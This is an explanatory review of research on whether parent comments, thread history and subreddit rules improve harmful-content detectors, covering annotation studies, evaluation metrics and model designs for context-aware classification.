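# Conversation history and community information as inputs to harmful-content detectors

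## Judging a comment alone or in its setting

A harmful-content detector is a classifier that takes an online comment and returns a verdict, or a score for how likely the comment is to be toxic, hateful or against the rules of the place where it was posted. Moderators rely on detectors because there are too many comments for people to read. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of over two billion Reddit comments in 2020 alone. Most detectors of the past decade took each comment as input without any of its context.

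Whether a comment seems toxic can depend on the comment it answers. "Nope, I don't think so" is an unremarkable reply to someone asking whether a shop opens on Sundays. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) imagine it as the reply to "might it be that I am sincere?", where it comes close to calling the other person a liar. They also had crowd workers label real discussions between Wikipedia editors. The workers found a remark containing the words "Pigs Are People Too" toxic only if they could see the comment it answered, which asked what would follow if a certain user were a lesbian. Context can also make a comment seem less toxic. Workers who saw a comment ending "Burn a gay?" alone found it toxic, but those who knew that the previous comment was about a flame drawn on top of a gay pride emblem did not.

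The target comment is the comment the classifier has to judge, and the parent comment is the comment or post it directly answers. The thread history is the original post and all comments between it and the target. A context-blind classifier computes f(comment) from the target's text alone. A classifier that uses context computes f(comment, history, community, rules), where "community" stands for community identity, usually the subreddit's name, and "rules" stands for the rule text, the wording of that community's rules. A system may use only some of these inputs. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, for instance, gave their classifiers the parent comment and nothing earlier. How much each extra input helps has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on where the correct labels come from.

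### Reddit's communities and their rules

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where all of these inputs are public. A user starts a thread by posting a link or text. Others comment on the post or on one another's comments, so the thread forms a tree in which every comment has one parent and a single path back to the post. Each thread belongs to a subreddit, a community with its own name (such as r/AskReddit), subject, and volunteer moderators. Users have created and run subreddits since 2008. By 2018 there were more than a million, many of them inactive (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018, *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*).

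Fiesler and colleagues describe three layers of formal governance on Reddit. The company has a user agreement and a content policy; redditors have written a site-wide code of manners, the "reddiquette"; and the moderators of each subreddit may set local rules. Under Reddit's *Content Policy*, moderators enforce the community rules, and the company's admins enforce the platform-wide ones. Moderators can remove contributions and ban users, and AutoModerator helps them by flagging comments that match text patterns. Reddit is also testing Rules Hub, an AI-powered tool for moderators, and opened the test to more of them in August 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026).

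Rules are optional for subreddits. Fiesler and colleagues found them in 523 of 1,000 subreddits drawn from the 10,000 most popular, and estimated that about a quarter of the top 100,000 had any. Most writing and art communities, which worry about ownership and formatting, had rules (79% and 78%), compared with 6% of subreddits that a few friends use privately.

Communities also differ in what their rules cover. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, classified 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities that account for about two thirds of Reddit's activity. Some 72% of these communities had a rule about respect for others, but only 43% regulated advertising and self-promotion, 36% links and outside content, and 20% divisive subjects such as politics. An insult therefore breaks a written rule in most of these communities, while a link to one's own shop breaks a rule in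 some but not in others. Communities also change their rules, after 378 days on average, so a model that receives rule text needs the version in force when the comment was posted.

Size explains a good part of the variation. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) followed the rule pages of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that growing communities added rules whether or not their peers did. Moderators who serve several subreddits carry rules from one to another. Communities on similar topics copy each other's rules about content but resist copying rules about behaviour, and communities that share many users tend to diverge in their rules, so two subreddits with many of the same users can hold the same comment to different standards.

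### Labels from annotators and labels from moderators

Researchers need labelled comments to train and evaluate classifiers, and many pay annotators to label them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three crowd workers about each comment, averaged their answers and rounded the result to toxic or non-toxic. Here, "toxic" means a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that is likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Annotators may not belong to the community, and they see only what the researcher shows them. If they see the parent comment or the thread before they answer, their judgement is an in-context label. A comment is context-sensitive if its label changes when annotators see its context. For years, researchers rarely collected in-context labels. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues reviewed the public toxicity datasets in 2020, they found no English dataset that included both the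 preceding comments and labels from people who had read them.

Moderators produce labels as a by-product of their work. Comments they remove under their community's rules are labelled as violations, and comments they leave up are labelled as harmless, as in NormVio, the Reddit dataset of Park and colleagues. Unlike crowd workers, moderators can read the whole thread and usually know the local customs. But breaking a community's rules is different from being toxic. A polite advertisement can break a rule without being toxic, and a subreddit may tolerate swearing that an outsider would label as toxic. If a detector improves on one kind of label, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will improve on the other.

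Removals are also noisy. Park and colleagues warn that the remaining comments may include violations that moderators missed, and that moderators' biases affect which comments they remove. For *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits over five years and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved automated moderation. Not every removal is therefore an in-context judgement, because tools that match text patterns ignore context. Alipour and colleagues also conclude from information-theoretic tests that the disputed cases are inherently harder to decide and that improving the models is unlikely to solve the problem. It is unreasonable to expect a classifier to score perfectly against labels on which moderators disagree.

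### Perspective API, the standard context-blind classifier

The best-known context-blind classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that use or study it.

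Perspective's score depends on the text alone, so a sentence gets the same number in a support group as in a forum for trash talk. Only the first 501 characters count, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. The annotators who labelled the training data did not see the surrounding conversation either. Hartmann and colleagues list predictable errors: Perspective marks counterspeech as hateful, over-flags slurs that a group has reclaimed, and misses implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. Park and colleagues found that it missed 42% of the rule violations in their data, though Jigsaw never built it to find many of those, such as spam and wrong formatting.

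Older results with Perspective need careful interpretation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real forum, and each study picked its own threshold for calling a comment toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or changelogs, so two papers that both report a "Perspective baseline" may have tested different classifiers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text snippets, with a later version, about 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

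Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare other detectors with it on those texts.

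### Precision, recall, F1 and ROC AUC

Suppose that a classifier judges 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comment | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless comment | 60 | 840 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, here 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low. For the harmful class it is 54.5 out of 100, and for the harmless class it is 94.4. Macro F1 is the average of these two scores, 74.5, and so gives the rare harmful class as much weight as the common one. Micro F1 pools all decisions before calculating a score. When every comment gets exactly one label and both classes count, it equals accuracy, which is 90% here.

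A rule that passes every comment would match the classifier's 90% accuracy, because it is right about all 900 harmless comments, but it would catch nothing. Its macro F1 would be 47.4. If the larger class makes up a share p of the comments, always guessing that class gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) on it and 0 on the other, for a macro F1 of p/(1 + p). This is always below one half because p is less than 1. In the larger set that Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled in context, 151 of 10,000 comments were toxic, so passing everything would score 98.5% on accuracy and 49.6 on macro F1.

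ROC AUC does not require a threshold. It is the probability, in percent, that the classifier scores a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. Pavlopoulos and colleagues chose it because toxic comments are so rare. But it can also mislead, because it does not depend on how rare they are. If the classifier from the table made errors at the same rates in a community where only 10 in 1,000 comments are harmful, it would flag 6 of the 10 harmful comments and 66 of the 990 harmless ones. Recall would stay at 60% and ROC AUC need not change, but precision would drop from 50% to about 8%, and F1 on the harmful class from 54.5 to 14.6. A fall in F1 between two communities therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier ranks comments worse in the second.

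### The condition for a gain

Context can improve a classifier only if it carries information about the label that the comment's text lacks. If Y is the label, C the text and X the context, the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) must be greater than zero, meaning that knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. An ideal classifier would then predict the label's probability better with X, but a real one has to learn from examples how to use X and may get worse if it has few of them.

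The way researchers collect labels can determine whether context improves a detector's measured performance. If the annotators saw only the target comment, the parent comment had no influence on their labels. A model that already classifies the comment well from its text alone then has nothing to gain from the parent when it is scored against those labels, even if the parent changes what the comment means.

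With in-context labels, the number of context-sensitive comments limits the gain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues think this is probably why the parent comment did not help their classifiers. Such comments made up about one in twenty of a small sample, which they consider too few for a model to learn from and too few to matter much in the test. The first reason is plausible, but the second depends on the metric. In the earlier table, if the thread revealed 20 of the 40 harmful comments that the classifier missed, accuracy would rise only from 90% to 92%, but F1 on the harmful class would rise from 54.5 to 66.7. ROC AUC, the metric in their experiments, would also reflect such a change, because it compares harmful comments with harmless ones regardless of how rare the harmful ones are.

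Context can inform a classifier in different ways. Park and colleagues describe a removed comment that offers a link to a product. Judged by its text alone, the comment might have broken a rule about link format or a rule against spam. In the previous message, the same user had asked where to buy the product, which shows that the comment was spam. Here the history changes how the comment is read. A subreddit's name can help without changing how the comment is read. If moderators remove a tenth of all comments in one community and a hundredth in another, a classifier given the name can adjust its estimate of how likely removal is before it processes the comment's text. This works only for communities whose removal rates the classifier has had a chance to learn.

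## How often context changes human judgement

Researchers measure how often context matters by having people label the same comments with and without it, then counting the labels that differ. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this with 250 random comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the target comment, while another also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. No worker was in both groups, so nobody could remember a parent comment while judging its reply alone. Each group gave three judgements per comment.

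The workers without context labelled 11 comments toxic, and those with context labelled 16. Both groups labelled seven of the same comments toxic. They disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labelled toxic only by the workers with context, and four only by those without it.

### What a 5% change costs a classifier

Suppose a context-blind classifier perfectly reproduces the labels of the workers who saw no context, and a researcher scores it against the in-context labels. It flags 11 comments, of which seven are toxic, and misses nine other toxic comments. Its accuracy is 237/250, or 94.8%, but passing every comment would give 93.6%, only 1.2 points less. On the toxic class, its recall is 7/16 (44%), its precision is 7/11 (64%), and its F1 is 2 × 7/(11 + 16), or 51.9 out of 100.

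This ceiling applies to a classifier trained to imitate annotators who saw no context. A classifier trained on in-context labels might do better, even without the parent comment as input, because some wordings are toxic more often than others. It still could not distinguish between individual uses of the same wording, so a sarcastic "Great argument!" would get the same score as a sincere one.

### How much of the change is noise

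Labels changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%, and with so few comments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If changes were equally likely to go either way, at least nine of the 13 would go towards toxic about 13% of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in toxicity, but the 13 changed labels alone would not establish one.

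A bigger problem is that nobody measured how often two panels would disagree when shown the same information. If each worker has a one-in-three chance of calling a borderline comment toxic, a panel of three will label it toxic by majority vote 26% of the time, and two such panels will disagree about it 38% of the time. If 34 of the 250 comments were like this, about 13 labels would change even if context had no effect.

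Individual raters are noisy. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared single raters with the majority of the other raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the majority considered harmless, single raters called 6% toxic when the comment never used the word "you" and 10% when it used the word four or more times. Using three judgements per comment reduces this noise but does not remove it.

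Two groups of annotators may also rate content differently because of who belongs to them. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators from the group a text targets with annotators outside it. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Asians, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues' larger dataset suggests that differences in workers or set-up can affect toxicity labels more than context does. Workers labelled 10,000 Wikipedia comments alone and another 10,000 with the parent comment. They found 0.6% toxic without context and 1.5% with it, so context again went with more toxicity. But in the small experiment, workers without context had found 4.4% toxic, about seven times the corresponding share in the large dataset. Both samples were random draws from talk pages, and chance cannot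 plausibly explain such a gap, so it probably came from the workers or the set-up.

### News comments and tweets

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used a much larger sample of 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. The original raters had seen each comment alone, while five new raters judged each one with its parent comment in view. The binary label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments, close to the Wikipedia result, but this time context more often made comments seem less toxic than more toxic. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. In one case, 70% of the original raters labelled a reply toxic because it asked whether someone was revealing their "innate bigotry and racism". None of the new raters did, because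 they could see that it answered a complaint that people who had ruined their own country's environment were coming to do the same here.

The figures for rising and falling scores exaggerate the effect of context. The five new raters could only produce scores in steps of 20 percentage points. Xenos and colleagues report ten original raters per comment, while Yue counts four for two thirds of the comments. If exactly one original rater called a comment toxic, its score was therefore 10% or 25%. The new raters could not match either score, so the comment had to count as changed.

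Yue re-examined 9,903 of these comments and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. The original raters called 7.2% toxic, compared with 1.2% for raters who saw the parent comment. A fall of six points requires at least 6% of the labels to change, slightly more than the 5.3% in the original paper, so the two papers must use different criteria for toxicity. It is also doubtful that seeing the parent comment explains the whole fall. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, object that the two sets of labels come from different projects, different platforms and very probably different people.

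Papers describe the direction of this result inconsistently. Xenos and colleagues call it consistent with the Wikipedia experiment, which had found more toxicity in context. Ljubešić and colleagues cite both datasets as showing more toxicity in context, although the news comments showed less.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, controlled better for differences between annotators. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled 8,018 tweets after reading the earlier tweets in each thread. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the tweets alone. They called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it. Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 in context. For example, "hell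 yeah bitches hate that shit" looks less abusive once the reader knows it answers a friend who has promised to stop using the word.

Menini and colleagues give only the totals, so the number of changed labels is unknown. It must be at least 672 (8% of the tweets) and could be as high as 28% if no tweet was labelled abusive both times. Their sample may also over-represent harmless swearing, because they could recover only tweets that were still online, and abusive tweets had disappeared more often than others. If the remaining tweets were mostly jokes between friends, context would make more of them look harmless than it would in a fresh sample.

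Context lowered the share of tweets that workers called abusive by about eight percentage points, regardless of its length. The share fell from 20% to 12% for tweets with one tweet before them, from 18% to 10% for those with two to five, and from 14% to 6% for those with more. The share in context was lower for longer threads because their tweets looked less abusive even when workers saw them alone.

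### Reddit comments chosen for hate words

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports the highest rate of change, with 38.3% of judgements changing when annotators saw the parent comment. The researchers searched Reddit for comments containing hate words and paired each one with its parent and with its replies, which produced 6,846 pairs of a parent and a target comment. Annotators chose between hate, neutral and counter-hate, which means that the comment challenges hate in another comment. The 38.3% figure does not support the abstract's phrase "most comments".

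Counter-hate labels depended most on context, as expected, because counter-hate is defined by what a comment replies to. Of the comments that annotators labeled counter-hate when they could see the parent comment, only 26% got that label without it, while 55% were labeled neutral and 19% hate. For example, "The poor mail carrier in that neighborhood doesn't deserve that" seems neutral until the reader knows that it replies to a threat to foul a woman's mailbox.

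Fewer labels change when counter-hate and neutral comments are merged into one non-hateful class. The published shares then imply that about 21% of labels changed, with about 12% of comments labelled hateful only in context and 9% only without it. As in the Wikipedia experiment, different people labelled the comments with and without context, so an unknown part of this change is noise.

### The same annotators, with whole threads

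Ljubešić and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. Ten experienced annotators labelled 10,759 YouTube comments from 100 discussions under videos about COVID-19, first as complete threads and two weeks later one by one in random order. Two annotators judged each comment in each round, and nobody judged the same comment in both. The researchers could therefore test whether context changed how much the same people agreed with one another.

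Annotators agreed more when they had context. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement, was 3.5 points higher on average, and eight of the ten annotators agreed more with their colleagues. The improvement was clearer for replies than for comments that started an exchange. The paper acknowledges that higher agreement does not prove the labels are more accurate. An aggressive thread might, for instance, make everyone judge its comments more harshly.

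Annotators without context chose "acceptable" only 2.5 percentage points more often than those with it, but context changed judgements of the rare comments inciting violence a lot. In 62 pairs of judgements, the annotator with context chose "violent" and the one without chose "acceptable", while the reverse happened 23 times. For example, both annotators who read "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" in its thread knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress and called the comment violent, while the two who saw only the sentence called it acceptable. Most such extreme disagreements depended on the video's topic or the discussion as a whole, so showing annotators only the parent comment would not have resolved them.

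### Why the rates differ

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The table's third column gives changed labels as a share of all comments, and the fourth gives them as a share of comments that annotators called toxic, abusive or hateful in at least one of the two conditions. Several figures are bounds because the sources give only totals.

| Study | Sample and context | Changed, of all comments | Changed, of comments called harmful at least once | Effect of context |
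|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments; parent and title | 5.2% | 65% | More toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues, as counted by Yue | 9,903 random news comments; parent | At least 6% | At least 83% | Less toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets; earlier tweets in the thread | 8% to 28% | At least 46% | Less abusive |
| Yu and colleagues, hate against the rest | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hate words; parent | About 21% | About 57% | Slightly more hateful |

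Much of the spread therefore comes from sampling. Nobody would call most random Wikipedia comments toxic, with or without the parent comment, and these comments keep the overall rate low. A search for hate words leaves most of them out. Among comments that looked harmful to somebody, about half or more of the labels changed in every study. This measure doesn't show that context caused all of these changes, because two panels tend to disagree on borderline comments anyway.

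Xenos and colleagues showed that, within a single archive, the share of context-sensitive comments depends on how the comments are selected. They trained a model to predict which comments were context-sensitive, then had raters judge the 250 it ranked highest and 250 random ones. The highest-ranked set contained clearly more context-sensitive comments.

The rate also depends on the choice of labels. Yu and colleagues' rate is 38% with three labels but about 21% with two. The effect of the amount of context is harder to judge, because none of these four studies showed annotators the same comment with progressively more of its thread.

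Differences between annotators also cannot fully explain why context raises toxicity ratings in some studies and lowers them in others. Menini and colleagues drew on the same pool of workers twice and found less abuse in context, whereas Ljubešić and colleagues used the same ten people twice and found slightly more. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) cites the contrast between the Wikipedia and Twitter results as a sign that the effect is complex. The most likely explanation is how the comments sound without context. Context lowers the rating when it shows that people swearing at each other are friends, and raises it when it shows that a polite reply is an insult.

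### What people need to see in live-stream chat

In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) added context step by step. They collected 4,583 messages that had led moderators on Twitch, a live-video platform, to ban or suspend the sender. Three annotators who spent at least ten hours a week on such platforms decided which rule each message had broken. They first saw the message alone, then up to two minutes of the preceding chat, and finally the video from the same period.

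| | Message alone | With chat | With chat and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators share at least one rule | 54% | 75% | 75% |
| No identifiable reason for the moderation | 33% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

The chat resolved most of the unclear cases and the video very few. For 6.6% of the messages, annotators needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a Twitch emoji or an episode from the streamer's past. The chat made more difference for some rules than for others. Annotators classed 104 messages as discrimination without context and 101 with the chat, but the number they classed as harassment rose from 947 to 1,190. With the chat, they could almost always tell whom a harassing message was aimed at, which they usually could not do from the message alone.

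These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from Wikipedia. Moon and colleagues' annotators knew that a moderator had acted and had to work out why, rather than decide whether a comment was toxic. Live chat is also less explicit, since about 70% of the messages had fewer than four words and no thread structure showed what a message was answering.

Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate moderated messages from unmoderated ones. F1 was 70 with the message alone, 91 with the five preceding messages added, and 95 with the first five messages of the two-minute window added instead. Moon and colleagues suggest that moderators often act well after the offence, so the earliest messages contain the real cause. But a classifier could also score well by learning what chat tends to look like before a moderator steps in, without judging the message itself.

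The gains were uneven across rules. With the first five messages of the window, F1 rose from 52 to 61 for harassment and from 28 to 45 for incivility, but fell from 11 to 5 for discrimination. The test set had only about ten cases of discrimination, so that drop means little. A classifier without context did best against labels from annotators who had seen only the message, and one with chat history did best against labels from annotators who had read the chat.

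### Getting annotators to read the thread

Showing annotators a thread does not guarantee that they read it. In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers all the preceding comments, but the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers then showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and added a question about whether the parent was less toxic than the target comment, more toxic or equally toxic. Yu and colleagues instead showed workers the parent first, then made them wait briefly before they could open the target comment and again before they could answer.

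Pavlopoulos and colleagues give no figures for their observation, and what they observed probably depends on who the annotators are. Ljubešić and colleagues' annotators labelled whole threads of up to 200 comments and agreed better as a result, but each had already labelled about 52,000 comments in earlier projects. Yu and colleagues paid anonymous workers five cents per item. If workers skip the context, an experiment will underestimate how often context changes labels, while noise between groups has the opposite effect.

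Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) compromised between showing annotators only the parent comment and showing them the full thread. Their dataset, *ToxiREX*, covers Reddit discussions about major world events in six languages, and they judged it impractical to have annotators read dozens of comments. They divided each discussion into chains of four to ten comments, each answering the one before, and aimed for a length of five. Annotators saw the post's text, if it had any, and one chain laid out as on Reddit, with the comment to be judged highlighted. If they found a toxic implication, they had to write it down before answering further questions about it, which makes it harder to label a comment without understanding the exchange.

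Three annotators judged each of the nearly 3,000 comments in the test set. Even with context, they agreed only moderately on whether a comment was potentially toxic. Fleiss's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments in detail and found that many disagreements were about which implication to describe, where several answers were defensible. The comments were also hard to judge because OpenAI's GPT-4o had picked out the roughly 10% of chains that seemed toxic, and annotators had to decide whether a comment *might* seem toxic to someone. The annotators never judged the comments without context, so *ToxiREX* doesn't measure how often context changes their judgements.

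GPT-4o also labelled the 125,000 comments of the training set, with each chain in view. This avoids the problem of bored workers, but language models do not necessarily use context as people do. Yue tested seven other models and found that all of them flagged harmless comments too often when these addressed someone as "you", which is more common in replies deep in a thread. Showing the parent comment to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did not correct this. On the news comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, the toxicity found by human raters who saw the parent fell by 0.13 percentage points with each further level of replies, while the toxicity found by Haiku, shown the same parents, rose by 1.92 points per level.

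## How context is turned into model input

In this invented example, the subreddit r/HomeBaking has the rule "Be kind to beginners". The opening post (comment 1) reads "My third loaf in a row came out flat. What am I doing wrong?" Comment 2 answers "Some people should stay away from ovens." Comment 3, the target, replies to comment 2 with "Exactly what I was thinking." Nothing in those five words alone would lead a context-blind classifier to flag them. The target is unkind because it endorses comment 2, and comment 2 is unkind because comment 1 shows that it is aimed at someone asking for help. To detect this, the classifier needs both earlier comments and a way to connect them.

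Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder such as BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. Each layer then uses self-attention to replace every token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all tokens in the same input. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K contain learned transformations of the token vectors and d is the length of each transformed vector. Words from two comments can therefore influence each other directly only if both comments are in the same input.

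### One encoder with a separator token

Pavlopoulos and colleagues joined the parent and target comments into one input with a separator token between them, the same format BERT's original training used for pairs of sentences. A special token at the start gathers information from the whole input, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons turns that token's vector into a toxicity probability. Only this network, which has about 99,000 weights, starts from random values. The researchers also adjusted BERT's top three layers.

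In the baking thread, "Exactly" can interact with every word of comment 2 in every layer, but only the separator and the order of the texts indicate which comment to classify. If comment 3 read "That was unkind", the input would still contain an insult, and a poorly trained model could label comment 3 as harmful even though it objects to the insult.

The risk is greater if a model was never trained on pairs of comments, because it has had no chance to learn that the two have different authors. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also fed the joined texts to Perspective and to a BERT model trained on single comments, without retraining either.

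### Separate encoders for parent and target

The alternative is to encode the two comments separately and concatenate their vectors. *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* (2018) did this with tweets and their context tweets. Pavlopoulos and colleagues could not fit two copies of BERT on their graphics processor, so they encoded the target with BERT and the parent with a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes words in order, updating a running summary, and a bidirectional one does this in both directions.

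If p is the parent comment's vector and t the target's, the next layer computes tanh(Wₚp + Wₜt + b). The target's vector always occupies the same position, so the two comments cannot be confused. However, the model compares only summaries of the comments. It encodes "Exactly what I was thinking" without any information about what the writer agrees with, so it can recognise an endorsed insult only if the target's vector preserves the agreement and the parent's preserves the insult.

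The LSTM also had to learn from scratch how to represent a parent comment. Only about 90 of the 6,000 comments in each training set labelled in context were toxic. Neither the LSTM design nor the separator reliably improved results.

### A recurrent network over the whole thread

Park and colleagues extended separate encoding to threads of any length. BERT turns the three baking comments into vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, and a recurrent network combines them in order: h₁ = g(h₀, v₁), h₂ = g(h₁, v₂), h₃ = g(h₂, v₃). The classifier uses h₃, so the target is always the last comment. The model can learn that a reply follows an insult but still cannot match individual words across comments.

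The paper calls the recurrent network an LSTM in one place and a two-layer GRU, a similar but simpler network, in another. The parameter counts suggest it was the GRU. Adding history raises the model's trainable weights from 109 million to 116 million, which is closer to the size of two GRU layers of the stated size (7.1 million weights) than two LSTM layers (9.4 million).

The models with history have seven million extra weights, which start from random values. Park and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of nine rule types, so the classifier for a rare type such as trolling had to learn all of these weights from few examples. Models with history tended to do worse on the rare types, and Park and colleagues suspect the extra weights are the reason. These models also took about three times as long to train.

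He, May and Lerman (2024) write in *CPL-NoViD* that recurrent networks lose information over long sequences. This is unlikely to matter much in their experiments, where threads have at most six comments. Their evidence that training these networks is unstable is more convincing. When they cut the training data to 10 or 50 examples per rule type, a recurrent model failed to learn at all from one of three random starting points.

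### A prompt that ends in a question

He and colleagues instead combined the subreddit's name, its rule and the comments into one text. For the baking thread, the text would begin "In the r/HomeBaking subreddit, there is a rule: Be kind to beginners. A conversation took place", followed by the three numbered comments, and end with "Does the last comment violate the subreddit rule?" and a blank for the model to fill. They used T5, a Google model already trained to fill gaps in text, and trained it further to raise the probability of "Yes" for violations and "No" for other comments. If T5 assigned "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.04, with the rest spread over other words, the violation score would be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 75%.

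This design adds no new weights, because T5 can already assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It also allows the most comparisons. For example, the model can compare "beginners" in the rule with "third loaf" in comment 1 and "ovens" in comment 2. When trained on the full data, He and colleagues' model had scores that varied less between runs than the recurrent model's.

Many current systems ask a large language model similar questions without training it for the task, in which case its probabilities need calibration. Yue had the open model Qwen2.5-7B label news comments and flagged a comment when the total probability of the "toxic" answers was above one half. This flagged 57% of the comments, while human raters had called 7.6% toxic. Yue therefore also compared models with each model's threshold set so that it flagged as many comments as the raters had.

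*The Gray Area* tested eleven wordings of a prompt that contained a comment and its subreddit's name, description and rules. Across four open models, the choice of wording mattered less for the larger ones. The models wrote out their decisions, and the researchers had to set aside answers that included both "approve" and "remove" as the decision.

In a prompt, only words such as "the last comment" identify the target. Explicit labels may help. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) labels the target TGT and each earlier comment CTX in a prompt for recognising moderators' comments. Yue's results suggest that current models do not simply confuse the target with its context. A model that did should rate replies to toxic comments as more toxic once the prompt includes the parent. Yue measured how many times more likely a reply is to be rated toxic when its parent is toxic. Including the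 parent lowered this ratio for all seven language models but raised it for human raters, from 2.48 to 3.36. A model may still confuse the comments in particular threads, but on average these models erred in the opposite direction.

### A graph network over the comment tree

Suppose someone also answers comment 1 with "Try warmer water." This fourth comment is not on the path from the post to the target, so the designs above would normally leave it out. A graph network can include it by treating each comment as a node with a vector and each reply as a link. Each layer updates a node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. After one layer, comment 3's vector contains information from comment 2, and after two layers it also contains information from comment 1.

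*Graphically Speaking* uses this design to detect abuse, with vectors from BERT and about six million new weights per layer. The network also links every comment directly to the post. It classifies the target comment from that comment's node, so it is clear which comment is being judged, and it adds the target's original text vector in case the layers have diluted it. F1 was 76.2 with three layers, against 74.5 for BERT without context, and results with two to five layers did not differ significantly. In one example, the reply "No u" was abusive because of a homophobic insult three steps away, and only networks with three or more layers detected the abuse.

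In *Predicting Hateful Discussions on Reddit using Graph Transformer Networks and Communal Context*, Hebert, Golab and Cohen (2023) let every comment interact with every other in each layer. The attention score between comments i and j is (hᵢW_Q)(hⱼW_K)ᵀ/√d + b, where b is a learned number that depends on how many replies separate them. The network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much hate the discussion under a comment will contain, rather than classifying the comment itself. They tested it on 333,487 discussions from four subreddits.

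The 28% gain in accuracy that the abstract reports over models with limited context is a reduction in average squared error, from 1.485 for a graph network that reached only two replies away to 1.066. The network with the lower error also had ten layers rather than two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wider context.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the network could derive much of each label from its input without forecasting anything. A formula calculated the labels from users' votes and an existing BERT model's hate scores for the comment, its parent and the replies below it. The network received the votes and the same BERT model's vectors as input.

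The published label counts give further reason to doubt the result. About 77% of the comments have label 0, and the average label is 0.35. If the test comments have the same mix, predicting 0.35 every time would give a squared error of 0.55, about half that of the better network. Weighting the errors reported for each label by how common the label is gives 0.71 and 0.74, a gap of only 3%, which does not match the overall figures. The study is therefore weak evidence that wider context helps. *Multi-Modal Discussion Transformer* (Hebert, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) later applied a graph network to the more direct task of labelling individual comments as hate speech, and added images.

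### Three ways to add the community

The simplest way to add community identity is to put the community's name before the text, as Park and colleagues did: "r/HomeBaking Exactly what I was thinking." This adds a few tokens to the input and no new weights to the model. Because the encoder already has some representation of "home" and "baking", the name can be informative even if the subreddit was absent from training.

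A classifier can instead learn a vector for each community and combine it with the comment's vector. This could capture habits that the community's name does not reveal, but each vector starts from random values. He and colleagues count 2,310 subreddits in NormVio, so vectors of BERT's size (768 numbers each) would add 1.8 million weights. The dataset averages about 23 comments per subreddit, and most have far fewer, which is too few to learn a vector reliably. A new subreddit would have no trained vector.

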